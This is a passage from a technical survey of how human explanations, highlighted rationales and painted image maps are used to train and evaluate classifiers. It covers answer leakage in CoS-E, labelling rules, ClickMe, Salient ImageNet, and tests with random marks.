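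Many explanations pass these checks without explaining anything. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) sorted all 1,221 explanations in the development set by whether they added background knowledge and whether they revealed the answer.

| Adds knowledge? | Reveals the answer? | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" (what a basketball with a hole would not be: "full of air") | 4.8% |
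| Yes | Yes | Mexico is a large coffee producer (answer: "mexico") | 6.7% |
| No | No | "This word is most relevant" | 43.7% |
| No | Yes | "discount shop retail shop" (answer: "discount store") | 44.8% |

More than 88% of the explanations added no knowledge. One sentence, "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", appeared in 119 of the 1,221 items but was relevant to only one. Sun and colleagues suspect that workers used it as a placeholder. It has four words, the minimum the program accepted. A search for repeated explanations would have caught it.

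ECQA, a later dataset, explains the same questions more carefully, including why each wrong answer is wrong. Crowd workers who compared 120 pairs of explanations found useful background knowledge in 86% of those from ECQA and 30% of those from CoS-E. But ECQA's explanations also revealed the answer more often. When workers saw an explanation and the possible answers without the question, they could pick the correct answer for 78% of a sample from ECQA and 43% from CoS-E.

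It is fine for an explanation to reveal the answer when the reader is a person, who usually wants to know why that answer is right. This becomes a problem when researchers give the explanation to a model that is supposed to find the answer.

### How a leaked answer looks like learning

Rajani and colleagues trained BERT on the original version of the questions, which had three possible answers. Without explanations, its accuracy was 63.8%. Accuracy rose to 89.8% when each question came with its human explanation in both training and testing, and was still 84.5% when BERT got the explanation without the question. Rajani and colleagues call it unfair to give BERT the explanations in testing, because the people who wrote them knew the answers. When BERT had the explanations only in training, its accuracy was 65.5%.

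Suppose a training question asks where to find a cheap book, and the explanation is "discount shop retail shop". Choosing the answer that resembles the explanation is easier than working out where cheap books are sold, so training favours that shortcut, and the explanation becomes a spurious cue, like the exclamation mark. The shortcut also works in any test that supplies such explanations, but it won't work once the model is in use. New questions will come without explanations, since anyone who could write one would already know the answer.

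Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the explanations are removed. They trained T5, another small language model, on the version with five possible answers.

| Explanations in training | Accuracy with explanations in the test | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% (CoS-E), 55.0% (ECQA) | 57.0% |
| CoS-E, for every question | 78.5% | 48.2% |
| ECQA, for every question | 96.6% | 38.1% |

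The model trained on ECQA had the best score with explanations and the worst without them. Sun and colleagues got these figures after shuffling the sentences within each ECQA explanation, because the original explanations always start with the correct answer. In the original order, accuracy was 97.8% with explanations and 31.4% without.

They also argue that explanations help when they add knowledge without revealing the answer. On questions with such explanations, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 59.9% after training with just 5% of the CoS-E explanations, but there were only 59 of these questions. The baseline model had never seen explanations in training, and adding them to the test lowered its overall accuracy from 57.0% to 46.1%, so part of the gain may come from adapting to the extra text.

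Their results on QuaRTz, a set of questions about how quantities are related, are more convincing. Each question comes with a general statement that doesn't reveal the answer, for example that a denser substance weighs more than the same volume of a less dense one. T5 answered 70.9% of the questions correctly without the statements and 81.5% with them in both training and testing. This comparison is more realistic because someone can write a general statement before a particular question comes up.

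Another way to avoid leakage is to have a model write the explanation without knowing the answer. Rajani and colleagues trained an early GPT model to do this and gave its explanations to BERT. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6% on the version with three possible answers, but fell slightly, from 56.7% to 55.7%, on the harder version with five.

### Turning explanations into labelling rules

Hancock and colleagues converted explanations into small programs that label new examples. In their task about married couples, one sentence concerned Joan Ridsdale, who received a tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". The explanation was: "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2." Person 2 is the second person named, here Gordon. The method has five steps:

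1. A parser uses a hand-written grammar to list possible interpretations of the explanation. One is a rule that outputs 1 (married) if "her husband" is within three words of the second name, and 0 (no opinion) otherwise.
2. Filters discard any rule that gives the annotator's own example the wrong label, labels every sentence the same way, or duplicates another rule.
3. The remaining rules label thousands of new sentences. Some labels will be wrong. In "Mary left her husband for Paul", this rule would marry Mary to Paul.
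4. A statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others and gives more accurate rules more weight, much as MARTA does with workers.
5. An ordinary classifier trains on the combined labels.

Writing 30 explanations took about as long as labelling 60 examples.

| Task | F1 with 30 explanations | F1 with 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
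| Married couples | 0.501 | 0.159 | 3,000 to 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 0.423 | 0.326 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Kinases (a type of enzyme) that affect proteins | 0.473 | 0.421 | 150 to 300 |

The explanations had an advantage here because the rules could also use between 5,500 and 22,000 unlabelled examples. They also differed from typical crowd explanations, since graduate students wrote those for married couples and those for diseases came from translating existing computer rules into English. The method came with a list of the concepts its parser could handle, which probably encouraged phrases like "within three words".

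Interpreting the explanations perfectly would hardly have helped. When Hancock and colleagues replaced the parser's rules with correct ones written by hand, average F1 rose only from 0.466 to 0.468. People can explain one example well and still state a poor general rule. In one case, the annotator's reason was that "husband" came right before the first name. The rule that correctly expressed this reason was only 13.6% accurate, while a version using the second name instead was 66.2% accurate.

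The rules also don't control what the final classifier relies on. In the disease task, it gave a high weight to the phrase "could produce a", which no annotator had mentioned. That probably helped, but relying on features nobody mentioned could also do harm. With film reviews, the classifier could still learn from the labels to rely on the exclamation mark, even though nobody gave it as a reason.

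*Teach me how to Label* (2021) describes a later version that uses a language model instead of a hand-written grammar to produce the rules. A better parser would let annotators write more freely, but the classifier would still learn only from the labels those rules produce.

### When explanations can help

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, put these methods into one framework. Training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that are probable given the inputs $X$ and the targets $Y$:

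$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

An explanation can enter this formula in three places:

| Role | How the method uses the explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target ($Y$) | The model learns to write it | Predict, then explain |
| Input ($X$) | The model reads it before answering | CoS-E explanations in the test |
| Prior ($p(\theta)$) | Training uses it to favour some models over others | Highlight penalties, labelling rules |

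Hase and Bansal found no earlier study in which using written explanations as targets improved accuracy. They favour using explanations as inputs. To avoid leakage, their system looks up explanations that people wrote for other items in the training data, and never uses the new item's own explanation.

They tested this on an artificial task where they knew exactly what information was missing. Each item is a list of 20 numbers, for example one that begins 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40. The first number is an index that stands for a hidden set of four numbers, here 80, 40, 17 and 27. The second number determines which pair to count. Here it is 1, which means the first pair, so the label depends on whether the list has more 80s than 40s. A 2 would mean counting 17s and 27s. The explanation is the index together with its four hidden numbers.

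RoBERTa, trained on 5,000 lists with 500 different indices, reached about 62% accuracy without explanations, where guessing would give 50%. Training on ten times as many lists raised this to 87%. When the model could look up explanations from other lists, 5,000 lists were enough for more than 98%. Removing the index from the lists reduced accuracy to 55%, because the system could no longer match lists with the relevant explanations.

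In another version, Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations can steer a model away from a spurious cue. The irrelevant pair always pointed to the same label as the relevant one in the training data, but only half the time in the test data. Even with the right explanation for every list, the model relied on the relevant pair no more than on the irrelevant one, and its accuracy was about 75%. Either pair predicted the training labels perfectly, so the labels gave the model no way to learn what the explanations meant. The film reviews with exclamation marks have the same problem.

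From these experiments, they derive six conditions for this kind of look-up to work:

1. The item and explanation together tell the model more than it can work out from the item alone.
2. Some easily computed feature, like the index, links explanations to new items.
3. Explanations of some items are useful for others.
4. The model knows how to interpret the explanations, or can learn to.
5. The classifier works reasonably well before the look-up component starts training.
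6. The look-up component works reasonably well before the classifier starts training.

Looking up explanations produced no significant gain on e-SNLI or on two datasets about relations between people or things, with differences ranging from −0.35 to +0.63 percentage points. Hase and Bansal conclude that at least one of the conditions fails in these datasets, but they could not determine which. For e-SNLI, it could plausibly be the third, since an explanation like "Not all babies are blonde" explains one pair of sentences well but would help with few others.

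### Explanations in prompts

Large language models come closer to meeting the fourth condition because they can already interpret ordinary sentences. Hase and Bansal expected this to make explanations more useful, but they also expected an opposing trend, because explanations help less when a model has already learned the missing facts.

People can now put a few solved examples with explanations into a model's prompt. These explanations don't leak the answer to the new question, because they belong to other questions. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four models on six benchmarks. It compared explanations written by people, by the model itself and by another language model, using examples that the model had previously got wrong.

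On classification tasks, adding explanations often improved accuracy. Explanations from another language model often worked well and were competitive with human ones where both were available. In mathematics, the effect depended more on the model and on the explanation's source. Dhaini and colleagues also replaced explanations with ones from other examples. The prompts were partly robust to this, so matching the explanation to its example seems to matter but may not account for the whole benefit.

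*Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one example with a human explanation worked better than one with an automatic explanation, but five examples with automatic explanations worked best of all. Automatic explanations are also easier to produce in quantity. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), tuning the wording of explanations by hand on a small validation set can bring substantial improvements.

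Leakage remains a risk when a model is given an explanation of the same item it has to label. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) reports that four language models classified texts more accurately with human-written or machine-written explanations. Human explanations helped more on e-SNLI, and machine-written ones helped more on health claims. But e-SNLI's workers knew the label, and their explanations usually reveal it, so leakage may explain part of the human advantage there.

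### Explanations that rewrite the labelling guide

Explanations can also improve the instructions that a model follows for every item. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) studied a project that classifies what tutors do in online mathematics lessons. Two education experts had spent six months developing a guide with 29 labels, such as different ways of helping a student. The researchers took the first version of the guide and tested whether a language model could improve it with a few hours of the experts' time.

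Six language models from different companies first used the early guide to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers measured disagreement about each remark as

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the models that chose label $c$. The score is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 1 if they all choose different labels.

The researchers used these scores to select contested remarks that covered many competing labels. Each expert labelled 60 of them and explained every choice, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol then used the 120 labels and explanations to rewrite the guide's entries for the 24 labels the experts had chosen. In two other versions of the study, experts either checked the model's proposed revisions or answered questions it generated about unclear rules.

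To compare the guides, the same six models used each one to label 4,032 other remarks, which the experts had already labelled. Each accuracy figure is an average over eight ways of combining the models' answers.

| Guide | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by the model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts checked the model's revisions (best version) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
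| Experts answered the model's questions (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained contested remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | About 300 hours | 57.8% |

Labelling and explaining helped most with the ten labels that had caused the most disagreement. Weighted F1 on these labels rose from 0.295 with the first version to 0.568, compared with 0.429 for the experts' final version.

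The difference between 2.8 and 300 hours exaggerates the saving. The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate for the whole project, including labelling the test remarks. The experts had also finished that work before the experiment began, so their explanations drew on six months of experience. Experts new to the task might not have explained the contested remarks as well.

The three methods also differed in more than the type of input. The experts always did the labelling and explaining last, after practising with the other two methods. Labelling and explaining also let the model revise 24 entries, while most versions of the question method changed only 12. But the best version of the question method changed 25, so the number of entries can't explain why the question method did worse.

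The study did not include a guide rewritten from the experts' labels alone. The 120 labels already showed the model how to settle the contested remarks, and it may have worked out many of the rules from them. Giving it the same labels without the explanations would show how much the explanations added.

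## Studies in which people mark images

Workers can mark evidence in a text by choosing among its words, but an image has no such units. The 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph mean nothing individually, and two people who both want to mark a dog's face will mark different pixels. Researchers have therefore had people uncover parts of a blurred picture, paint over parts of a clear one, or judge a visual pattern that a model has already learned to detect.

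Images have no natural units like words, so it is also hard to say which marks are necessary. Deleting "not" from "not worth the money" reverses its meaning, but Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* that people can usually still answer a question about a picture after someone blacks out random pixels. Almost no single pixel is necessary, and if the question is about a cat, any region that contains the cat is as sufficient as the cat alone. The marking task needs some other way to limit how much people mark.

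### Uncovering a blurred picture

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture, such as what game the people in it are playing. Das and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk a question and a blurred picture. Workers dragged the mouse over the parts they needed, and each stroke made that part sharper. A second group of workers then tried to answer the question from the partly sharpened picture. The researchers tried three versions:

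| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture and the correct answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, correct answer and original picture | 71.2% |
| No marking (the second group saw the original) | 80.0% |

Workers who didn't know the answer often stopped too early. A worker asked how many players were visible might sharpen two, answer "2" and never uncover the third. The version with the original picture gave workers the most information but produced the worst maps. Das and colleagues thought it was unnatural to look at a clear picture and imagine what someone without it would need. They chose the version with the blurred picture and the answer, which did best even though workers were told to sharpen as little as possible.

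About 800 workers made maps for 58,475 picture-question pairs in the training set and 1,374 in the validation set. Das and colleagues compared the validation maps with models' attention weights by shrinking every map to a 14 by 14 grid, ranking the cells, and correlating the rankings.

| Compared with the human maps | All maps | Only maps that avoid the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention model | 0.249 | 0.038 |
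| Hierarchical co-attention model (question level) | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Predicted eye movements of people with no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| A fixed map of the picture's centre | 0.458 | – |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | – |

A map that always highlights the centre matched people better than either model did, although it takes no account of the picture or the question. People tend to photograph and ask about things in the middle, so a high correlation can mean very little. To correct for this, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the central one. On the remaining maps, a preference for the centre lowers a method's score, so the negative score for eye movements is not surprising. The co-attention model still matched people a little. Both models are about ten years old, and attention weights are a disputed measure of what a model relies on.

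### The ClickMe game

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) describes Clicktionary, a game in which pairs of players worked together to identify pictures from the parts that one of them revealed. Finding a partner for every player was hard, so the game never covered more than a few hundred pictures. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, replaced one player with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe.

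The player sees a photograph from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, with the name of the object above it. The player paints the parts that are most informative for recognising the object. After the first click, the cursor paints wherever it goes, which stops players from marking only isolated spots. The network receives only the painted parts. The round ends when the network's top five predictions include the correct name, or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earn more points, which encourages players to paint the most informative parts first.

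Over eight months in 2017, 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. They mostly painted animals' faces and the distinctive parts of objects, such as wheels and cockpits. The average correlation between two players' maps of the same photograph was 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different photographs. The 200 most active players helped the network succeed equally often in the first and second halves of their rounds (53.6%), which suggests that they did not learn to mark what worked for the network instead of what people find informative.

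Linsley and colleagues also checked that the maps were sufficient for people to categorize images. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw each picture for 0.4 seconds and decided whether it contained an animal. They reached their best accuracy when only the most important 6% of the pixels were visible.

### Training on the painted maps

To train on the maps, Linsley and colleagues added an attention module to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015. The module strengthens or weakens the network's internal signals at each location, and they added a penalty when its weights departed from the human map. The table shows results for networks trained only on photographs that had maps. The last column gives each network's correlation with players' maps as a percentage of the correlation between players.

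| Network | Error rate | Match to people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 44% |
| ResNet-50, maps applied without an attention module | 61.3% | 31% |
| With attention module, no maps | 53.9% | 64% |
| With attention module, boxes around the painted area | 58.1% | 76% |
| With attention module, painted maps | 49.3% | 89% |

Training on the painted maps reduced the error rate by 4.6 percentage points. Training on boxes drawn around the same maps increased it by 4.2 points, although it also made the network match people more closely. A box includes background that nobody painted, so the detail in the maps seems to matter. Without the attention module, a network trained on the maps had a 31% match with people, about the same as the match between two maps of unrelated photographs.

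The gain shrank with more data. When Linsley and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet, with maps for about 15% of the photographs, the error rate fell from 27.3% to 26.2%. Higher accuracy alone also doesn't show that the networks learned from the content of the maps, since irrelevant image regions can sometimes train a model as well as relevant ones.

Even on pictures from another collection, the attention weights matched the outlines of animals and vehicles better after training on the maps, with an overlap (IoU) of 0.26 compared with 0.03 without the maps. However, ResNet-50 has connections that bypass the attention module, so the network could still have used the background that the module had weakened.

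Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used gradients instead, which can be computed for any network. They compared the ClickMe maps with the gradients of 84 trained networks and found that beyond a certain accuracy, more accurate networks matched people less. The network that matched people best reached 38% of the agreement between people. The most accurate network, which classified 85.8% of the pictures correctly, reached 22%. About half of the networks matched people no better than the average ClickMe map, which mostly marks the centre.

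Fel and colleagues then trained four networks with a penalty for differences between gradients and human maps. The penalty compares the two at several resolutions, so a network isn't penalised much for being a few pixels off, and it focuses on the areas ranked most important in each. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, changed most. Its match to people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Two older networks improved on both measures, while the fourth matched people better but was hardly more accurate. Fel and colleagues checked that the two older networks reach their published accuracy when trained with the same settings but without the maps. They describe no such check for the transformer, so the settings may account for part of its gain.

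Because the penalty directly trains the networks to match the maps, a separate experiment gives better evidence that their behaviour changed. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people and the networks pictures that revealed only some of the parts Clicktionary players had identified as most important. As more parts appeared, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose at a rate closer to people's than the original transformer's did, although nobody had trained it to do so. The retrained network could therefore make better use of the parts people consider important. The experiment did not test whether it would ignore a misleading background when the whole picture was visible.

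*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) applied the same training to six networks, including some newer designs. Fel and colleagues lacked the resources to try it on the largest models of 2022, and they suspect that training those would require more maps.

### Judging features instead of images

Painting, like highlighting words, doesn't show whether an unmarked area contains a harmful cue. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked workers directly whether something a model uses is a spurious cue. They asked about the model's features, the internal units whose values it combines to choose a class. One might respond to fur and another to water. The method has six steps:

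1. Train a network on pictures that have been deliberately altered to fool it. The features of such a network tend to correspond to patterns that people can recognise.
2. For each class, multiply each feature's average value by its weight in the decision for that class, and keep the five features with the highest results.
3. Show workers the five pictures that activate a feature most, with heatmaps of where it responds and versions that exaggerate the pattern. Next to these, show a definition of the class and three example pictures.
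4. Ask five workers whether the feature responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three choose the main object, the feature is "core". Otherwise it is spurious.
5. Find the 65 pictures in the class that activate the feature most. The feature's response at each location, scaled from 0 to 1, becomes a soft mask for each picture.
6. Ask five other judgments per spurious feature on whether the heatmaps for the strongest and weakest of the 65 pictures show the same thing.

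Workers judged 1,160 features in 232 classes and found 160 spurious ones, such as fingers for the class "band aid". In the final check, the majority said that the heatmaps showed the same thing for 152 of the 160. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes, and workers judged 630 of 5,000 features to be spurious.

Singla and Feizi report 205 workers with an average of 5.66 tasks each. That makes 1,160 tasks, but five workers per feature would require 5,800. The figures for the extension are consistent, since 137 workers with about 140 tasks each gives the 19,200 judgments needed for 3,840 new features.

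Both studies report majority votes for these judgments, but no coefficient of agreement. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) shows one close vote, on a feature for the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat. Three workers thought the feature responded to the mountain behind the animal, and two thought it responded to the ibex. If one of the three had voted differently, every mask for that feature would have changed from spurious to core. Publishing the vote counts would let a developer set aside such cases.

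The wording of the question mattered here too. In a pilot, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers called limbs spurious for the class "dog", since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. That definition has the same weakness as telling workers to mark a word only if its removal would lower their confidence. In the final version, Singla and Feizi asked whether the feature was part of the object.

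That definition is easier to apply, but it doesn't separate good evidence from bad. A flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is good evidence that a mostly hidden object is a matchstick. Singla and colleagues give this example and warn against removing all spurious features without looking at each class. A feature can also be core for one class and spurious for another, as mountains are for "volcano" and "Alpine ibex".

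### Measuring reliance with the masks

Singla and Feizi test a model by adding random noise to the masked part of a picture:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $z$ is random noise, $m$ is the mask and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, usually 0.25. At that setting, the noise has a strength of 0.2 where the mask is 0.8, and the picture stays the same where the mask is 0. If accuracy falls when noise is added to a region, the model was using that region. They preferred noise to blacking the region out because ordinary models are not trained on pictures with blacked-out regions.

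An ordinary ResNet-50 had learned to recognise drakes (male ducks) largely by their surroundings. It recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

Comparing models is harder because some tolerate noise better than others. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the difference between two accuracies by the largest difference possible at the model's average level:

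$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1-\bar a)}$$

Here $a_C$ is accuracy with noise outside the core regions, $a_S$ is accuracy with noise on them, and $\bar a$ is the average of the two. A model with $a_C$ of 90% and $a_S$ of 70% gets 0.5, while one with 60% and 40% gets 0.2. Among 42 models, vision transformers averaged 0.23 and convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet-50, averaged 0.41, which suggests that transformers relied more on context.

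Wang and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later criticised this test because its results depend on the noise settings and because some models, especially transformers, train on noisy pictures. Their replacement ranks the unaltered photographs in a class by how strongly they activate the spurious features, then compares accuracy at the top and bottom of the ranking, such as on otters in water and otters on land. All 89 models they tested were less accurate overall when the spurious cues were weak.

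Singla and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with the masks, either by adding noise outside the core regions or by penalising gradients there. The results are averages of four runs:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Noise outside core regions | Noise on core regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
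| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The 12-point gain from using both methods may not reflect a large shift towards the object. The training and the test put the same kind of noise in the same places, so the network may have learned to ignore noisy areas. The gradient penalty alone, which involves no noise, gained only 2.4 points, not much more than the variation between runs. Testing these networks on otters without water would show more clearly whether their reliance had changed.

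### What each method costs

Judging features is cheap because one decision applies to many pictures. At 10 cents per judgment, five judgments on each of 5,000 features cost $2,500. Checking the heatmaps took another 25,000 answers, which at the same rate would bring the total to about $5,000 before platform fees. The two steps produced 1,096,160 checked core masks on 565,950 photographs, at about half a cent per mask. Paying one worker 10 cents to mark each of those photographs would cost about $57,000.

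Less time is saved when the alternative is a fast game. Workers earned about $8 an hour, which implies 45 seconds per judgment and about 625 hours in total, or 4 seconds per photograph. ClickMe rounds lasted at most seven seconds, so its maps took no more than about 920 hours, or 17 seconds per photograph. Many players also took part for fun or the chance of a prize.

The number of answers needed to judge features depends on the number of classes, not pictures. Five features, five workers and two rounds of questions make 50 answers per class, so a class with fewer than 50 pictures would need fewer tasks if one worker marked every picture. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single person with a good interface could judge a class in 30 to 40 seconds, or all of ImageNet in about ten hours, but other workers' votes would no longer check that person's judgments.

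The cheaper masks also have gaps, because they cover only patterns that one network has learned, and only the five most important per class. Workers who judge features cannot add an ear that the network doesn't use, though workers who paint masks can. Singla and colleagues found that the core masks often missed part of the object, and enlarged the masks for their tests. Singla and Feizi also warn that the method may miss cues without a location, such as a person's gender.

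### Medical images and fake faces

Marking a tumour, unlike marking a dog's face, takes training, so *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses regions marked by radiologists. Where several marks overlap, it takes their union. The marks are coarse and often include a lot of normal tissue around a small abnormality, so the training penalises a network only for relying on areas outside them.

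*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) does the same with boxes, separately for each abnormality. If a scan shows two abnormalities, the evidence for each has to fall in its own box. The method keeps the locations with at least half of the maximum attribution score, and the penalty is the share of this evidence that lies outside the box. If 3 of 10 units lie outside, the penalty is 0.3. A network that uses one small spot inside the box gets no penalty, because requiring it to fill the box would teach it to use healthy tissue. This avoids the harm that boxes did in the ClickMe experiment, where the attention had to match the whole box.

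Neither penalty affects a spurious cue inside the marked region, such as a tube that crosses a diseased lung. Recognising a spurious cue outside the region may not require a specialist. Singla and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify hospitals, for example from a metal token visible in the hospitals' X-rays. A crowd worker could tell that the token is not part of a lung, so a project could have specialists mark disease and crowd workers judge suspicious features.

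Fake faces are difficult for a different reason, since people may think they are real and see nothing to mark. In *RLDF* (2026), 37 students and researchers without special training rated 14 fakes, most of which altered only part of the face, from 0 (looks completely real) to 5 (looks completely fake). The average was 2.34, slightly on the "real" side. These fakes were unusually hard, because automatic detectors had also failed on them, and the study included no real faces for comparison. Researchers who make their own fakes already know which part they changed, so they don't need anyone to mark it.

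Human marks have still been useful for easier fakes. CYBORG, a 2023 method, added human saliency maps to the training loss to improve the detection of synthetic faces, according to *Divisive Decisions* (2025). In *Seeing Through Deepfakes* (2025), four students reviewed 500 videos and images each and named the cues that gave the fakes away instead of marking regions. The researchers reduced the students' notes to four kinds of cue, including faces that look in inconsistent directions and heads that don't move with their bodies, and built a detector around them. A mask on a single face could not capture either of these two cues, because each is a mismatch between two parts of the scene.

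Training lay people may be cheaper than hiring specialists. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) taught participants where to look for flaws in fake faces, using short videos and practice questions with explanations. Some of the material was general, and some covered the typical flaws of a particular image generator. Marks based on one generator's flaws could become outdated when newer generators no longer produce those flaws, so a detector trained on those marks would need testing on fakes from newer generators.

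## Tests of whether training changes what the model relies on

Rationale supervision has often made models more accurate or brought their attributions closer to the evidence people marked. Neither result shows that a model now relies on that evidence. Accuracy can rise because the training penalty keeps a small network from memorising its training examples. The penalty also acts directly on the attributions, so they can match the marks better while the output still depends on an unmarked cue, such as an exclamation mark.

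Researchers have used three tests to tell these cases apart:

| Test | Procedure | Sign that human marks changed reliance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marks | Train again with the same penalty but randomly chosen words or regions | Human marks work better than random ones | Doesn't show what the model relies on |
| Planted cue | Add a known spurious cue to the training data, then remove or reverse it in the test | The model stays accurate | Natural cues may be harder to exclude |
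| Independent attribution | Measure reliance with a method that the penalty did not act on | These scores also move towards the human marks | The method may be wrong |

### Random words in place of human marks

Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on film reviews, hate speech and comments about public issues. For each text, they pointed the model at randomly chosen words, as many as people had marked, and drew them from the unmarked words where possible.

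Without an attention penalty, BERT trained on 500 film reviews had an F1 of 0.74 on other film reviews and 0.53 on Yelp reviews of local businesses. The table shows its F1 with each of five penalties, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | Film reviews, human marks | Film reviews, random marks | Yelp, human marks | Yelp, random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
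| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Mean squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Averaged over the five penalties, human marks raised F1 to 0.89 on film reviews and 0.76 on Yelp. Random marks raised it to 0.87 and 0.74, so about nine tenths of the gain did not depend on where people placed the marks. If the experiment had compared human marks only with no marks, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the annotators' choices.

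The unpenalised runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so part of the gain came from avoiding bad runs. The gain also depended on the training set being small. With all 1,472 training reviews, BERT scored 0.92 without a penalty, between 0.91 and 0.95 with human marks, and between 0.88 and 0.94 with random marks.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the penalty acts as noise that makes memorising harder. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that a model could fit them only by memorising the texts. BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps without a penalty, but not with one, and the loss curves for human and random marks looked similar. A penalty that encouraged BERT to spread its attention evenly made almost no difference on the 500 film reviews (0.73), so the useful noise seems to come from pushing attention towards particular words, even arbitrary ones.

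### Irrelevant regions in visual question answering

Image researchers had encountered the same problem earlier. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested two methods that train a model to use the regions people consider relevant when it answers questions about pictures. One, HINT, penalises a model when its gradients rank the regions differently from the maps that Das and colleagues collected with blurred pictures.

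The common answers in their main test set differ from those in the training set. For example, "no" is more frequent than "yes" in training but less frequent in the test. A model that ignores the picture and gives the common training answers should therefore do badly. Shrestha and colleagues trained HINT on the human maps, on inverted maps that highlighted the irrelevant regions, and on random maps.

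| Maps used in training | Accuracy on the training set | Accuracy when common answers change | Accuracy on an ordinary dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Random, new on every pass | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| None, with a penalty on all answers | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

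Human maps improved the result by eight points, and so did maps of the wrong regions. The last row comes from a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. It needed no maps and used only 1% of the training data.

The gain came almost entirely from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human maps and to 67.2% with irrelevant maps. Any training that weakens the tendency to answer "no" will raise accuracy on a test where "yes" is more common. The same training lowered accuracy on the ordinary dataset, where that tendency was useful.

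The human maps had some effect on what HINT relied on, since they brought its gradients closer to the human rankings than random maps did. But only 30% of its correct answers depended most on one of the three regions that people had found most relevant.

### Methods that pass the random-mark test

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, looked for a way to extract more from the human marks. Their method combines four demands, which between them cover all three readings of a mask:

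1. The model should answer correctly when it receives only the marked regions.
2. It should be unsure of the answer when it receives only the unmarked regions.
3. Its gradients for the unmarked regions should be close to zero.
4. Its attributions should resemble the human marks overall.

With human marks, this training raised accuracy on ordinary and out-of-domain questions, by up to 4.7 points on the latter. Random marks did not produce the improvement. So the failure that Shrestha and colleagues found is specific to particular methods, and human marks can contribute information when training makes fuller use of them.

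Faulty inputs may also have hidden the value of the marks. Many of these models receive a list of objects detected by another program instead of pixels. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only about 30% of their training questions came with all the objects needed to answer them. If the question is what animal a picture shows and the detector has mislabeled the cow, the penalty trains the model to rely on the wrong label.

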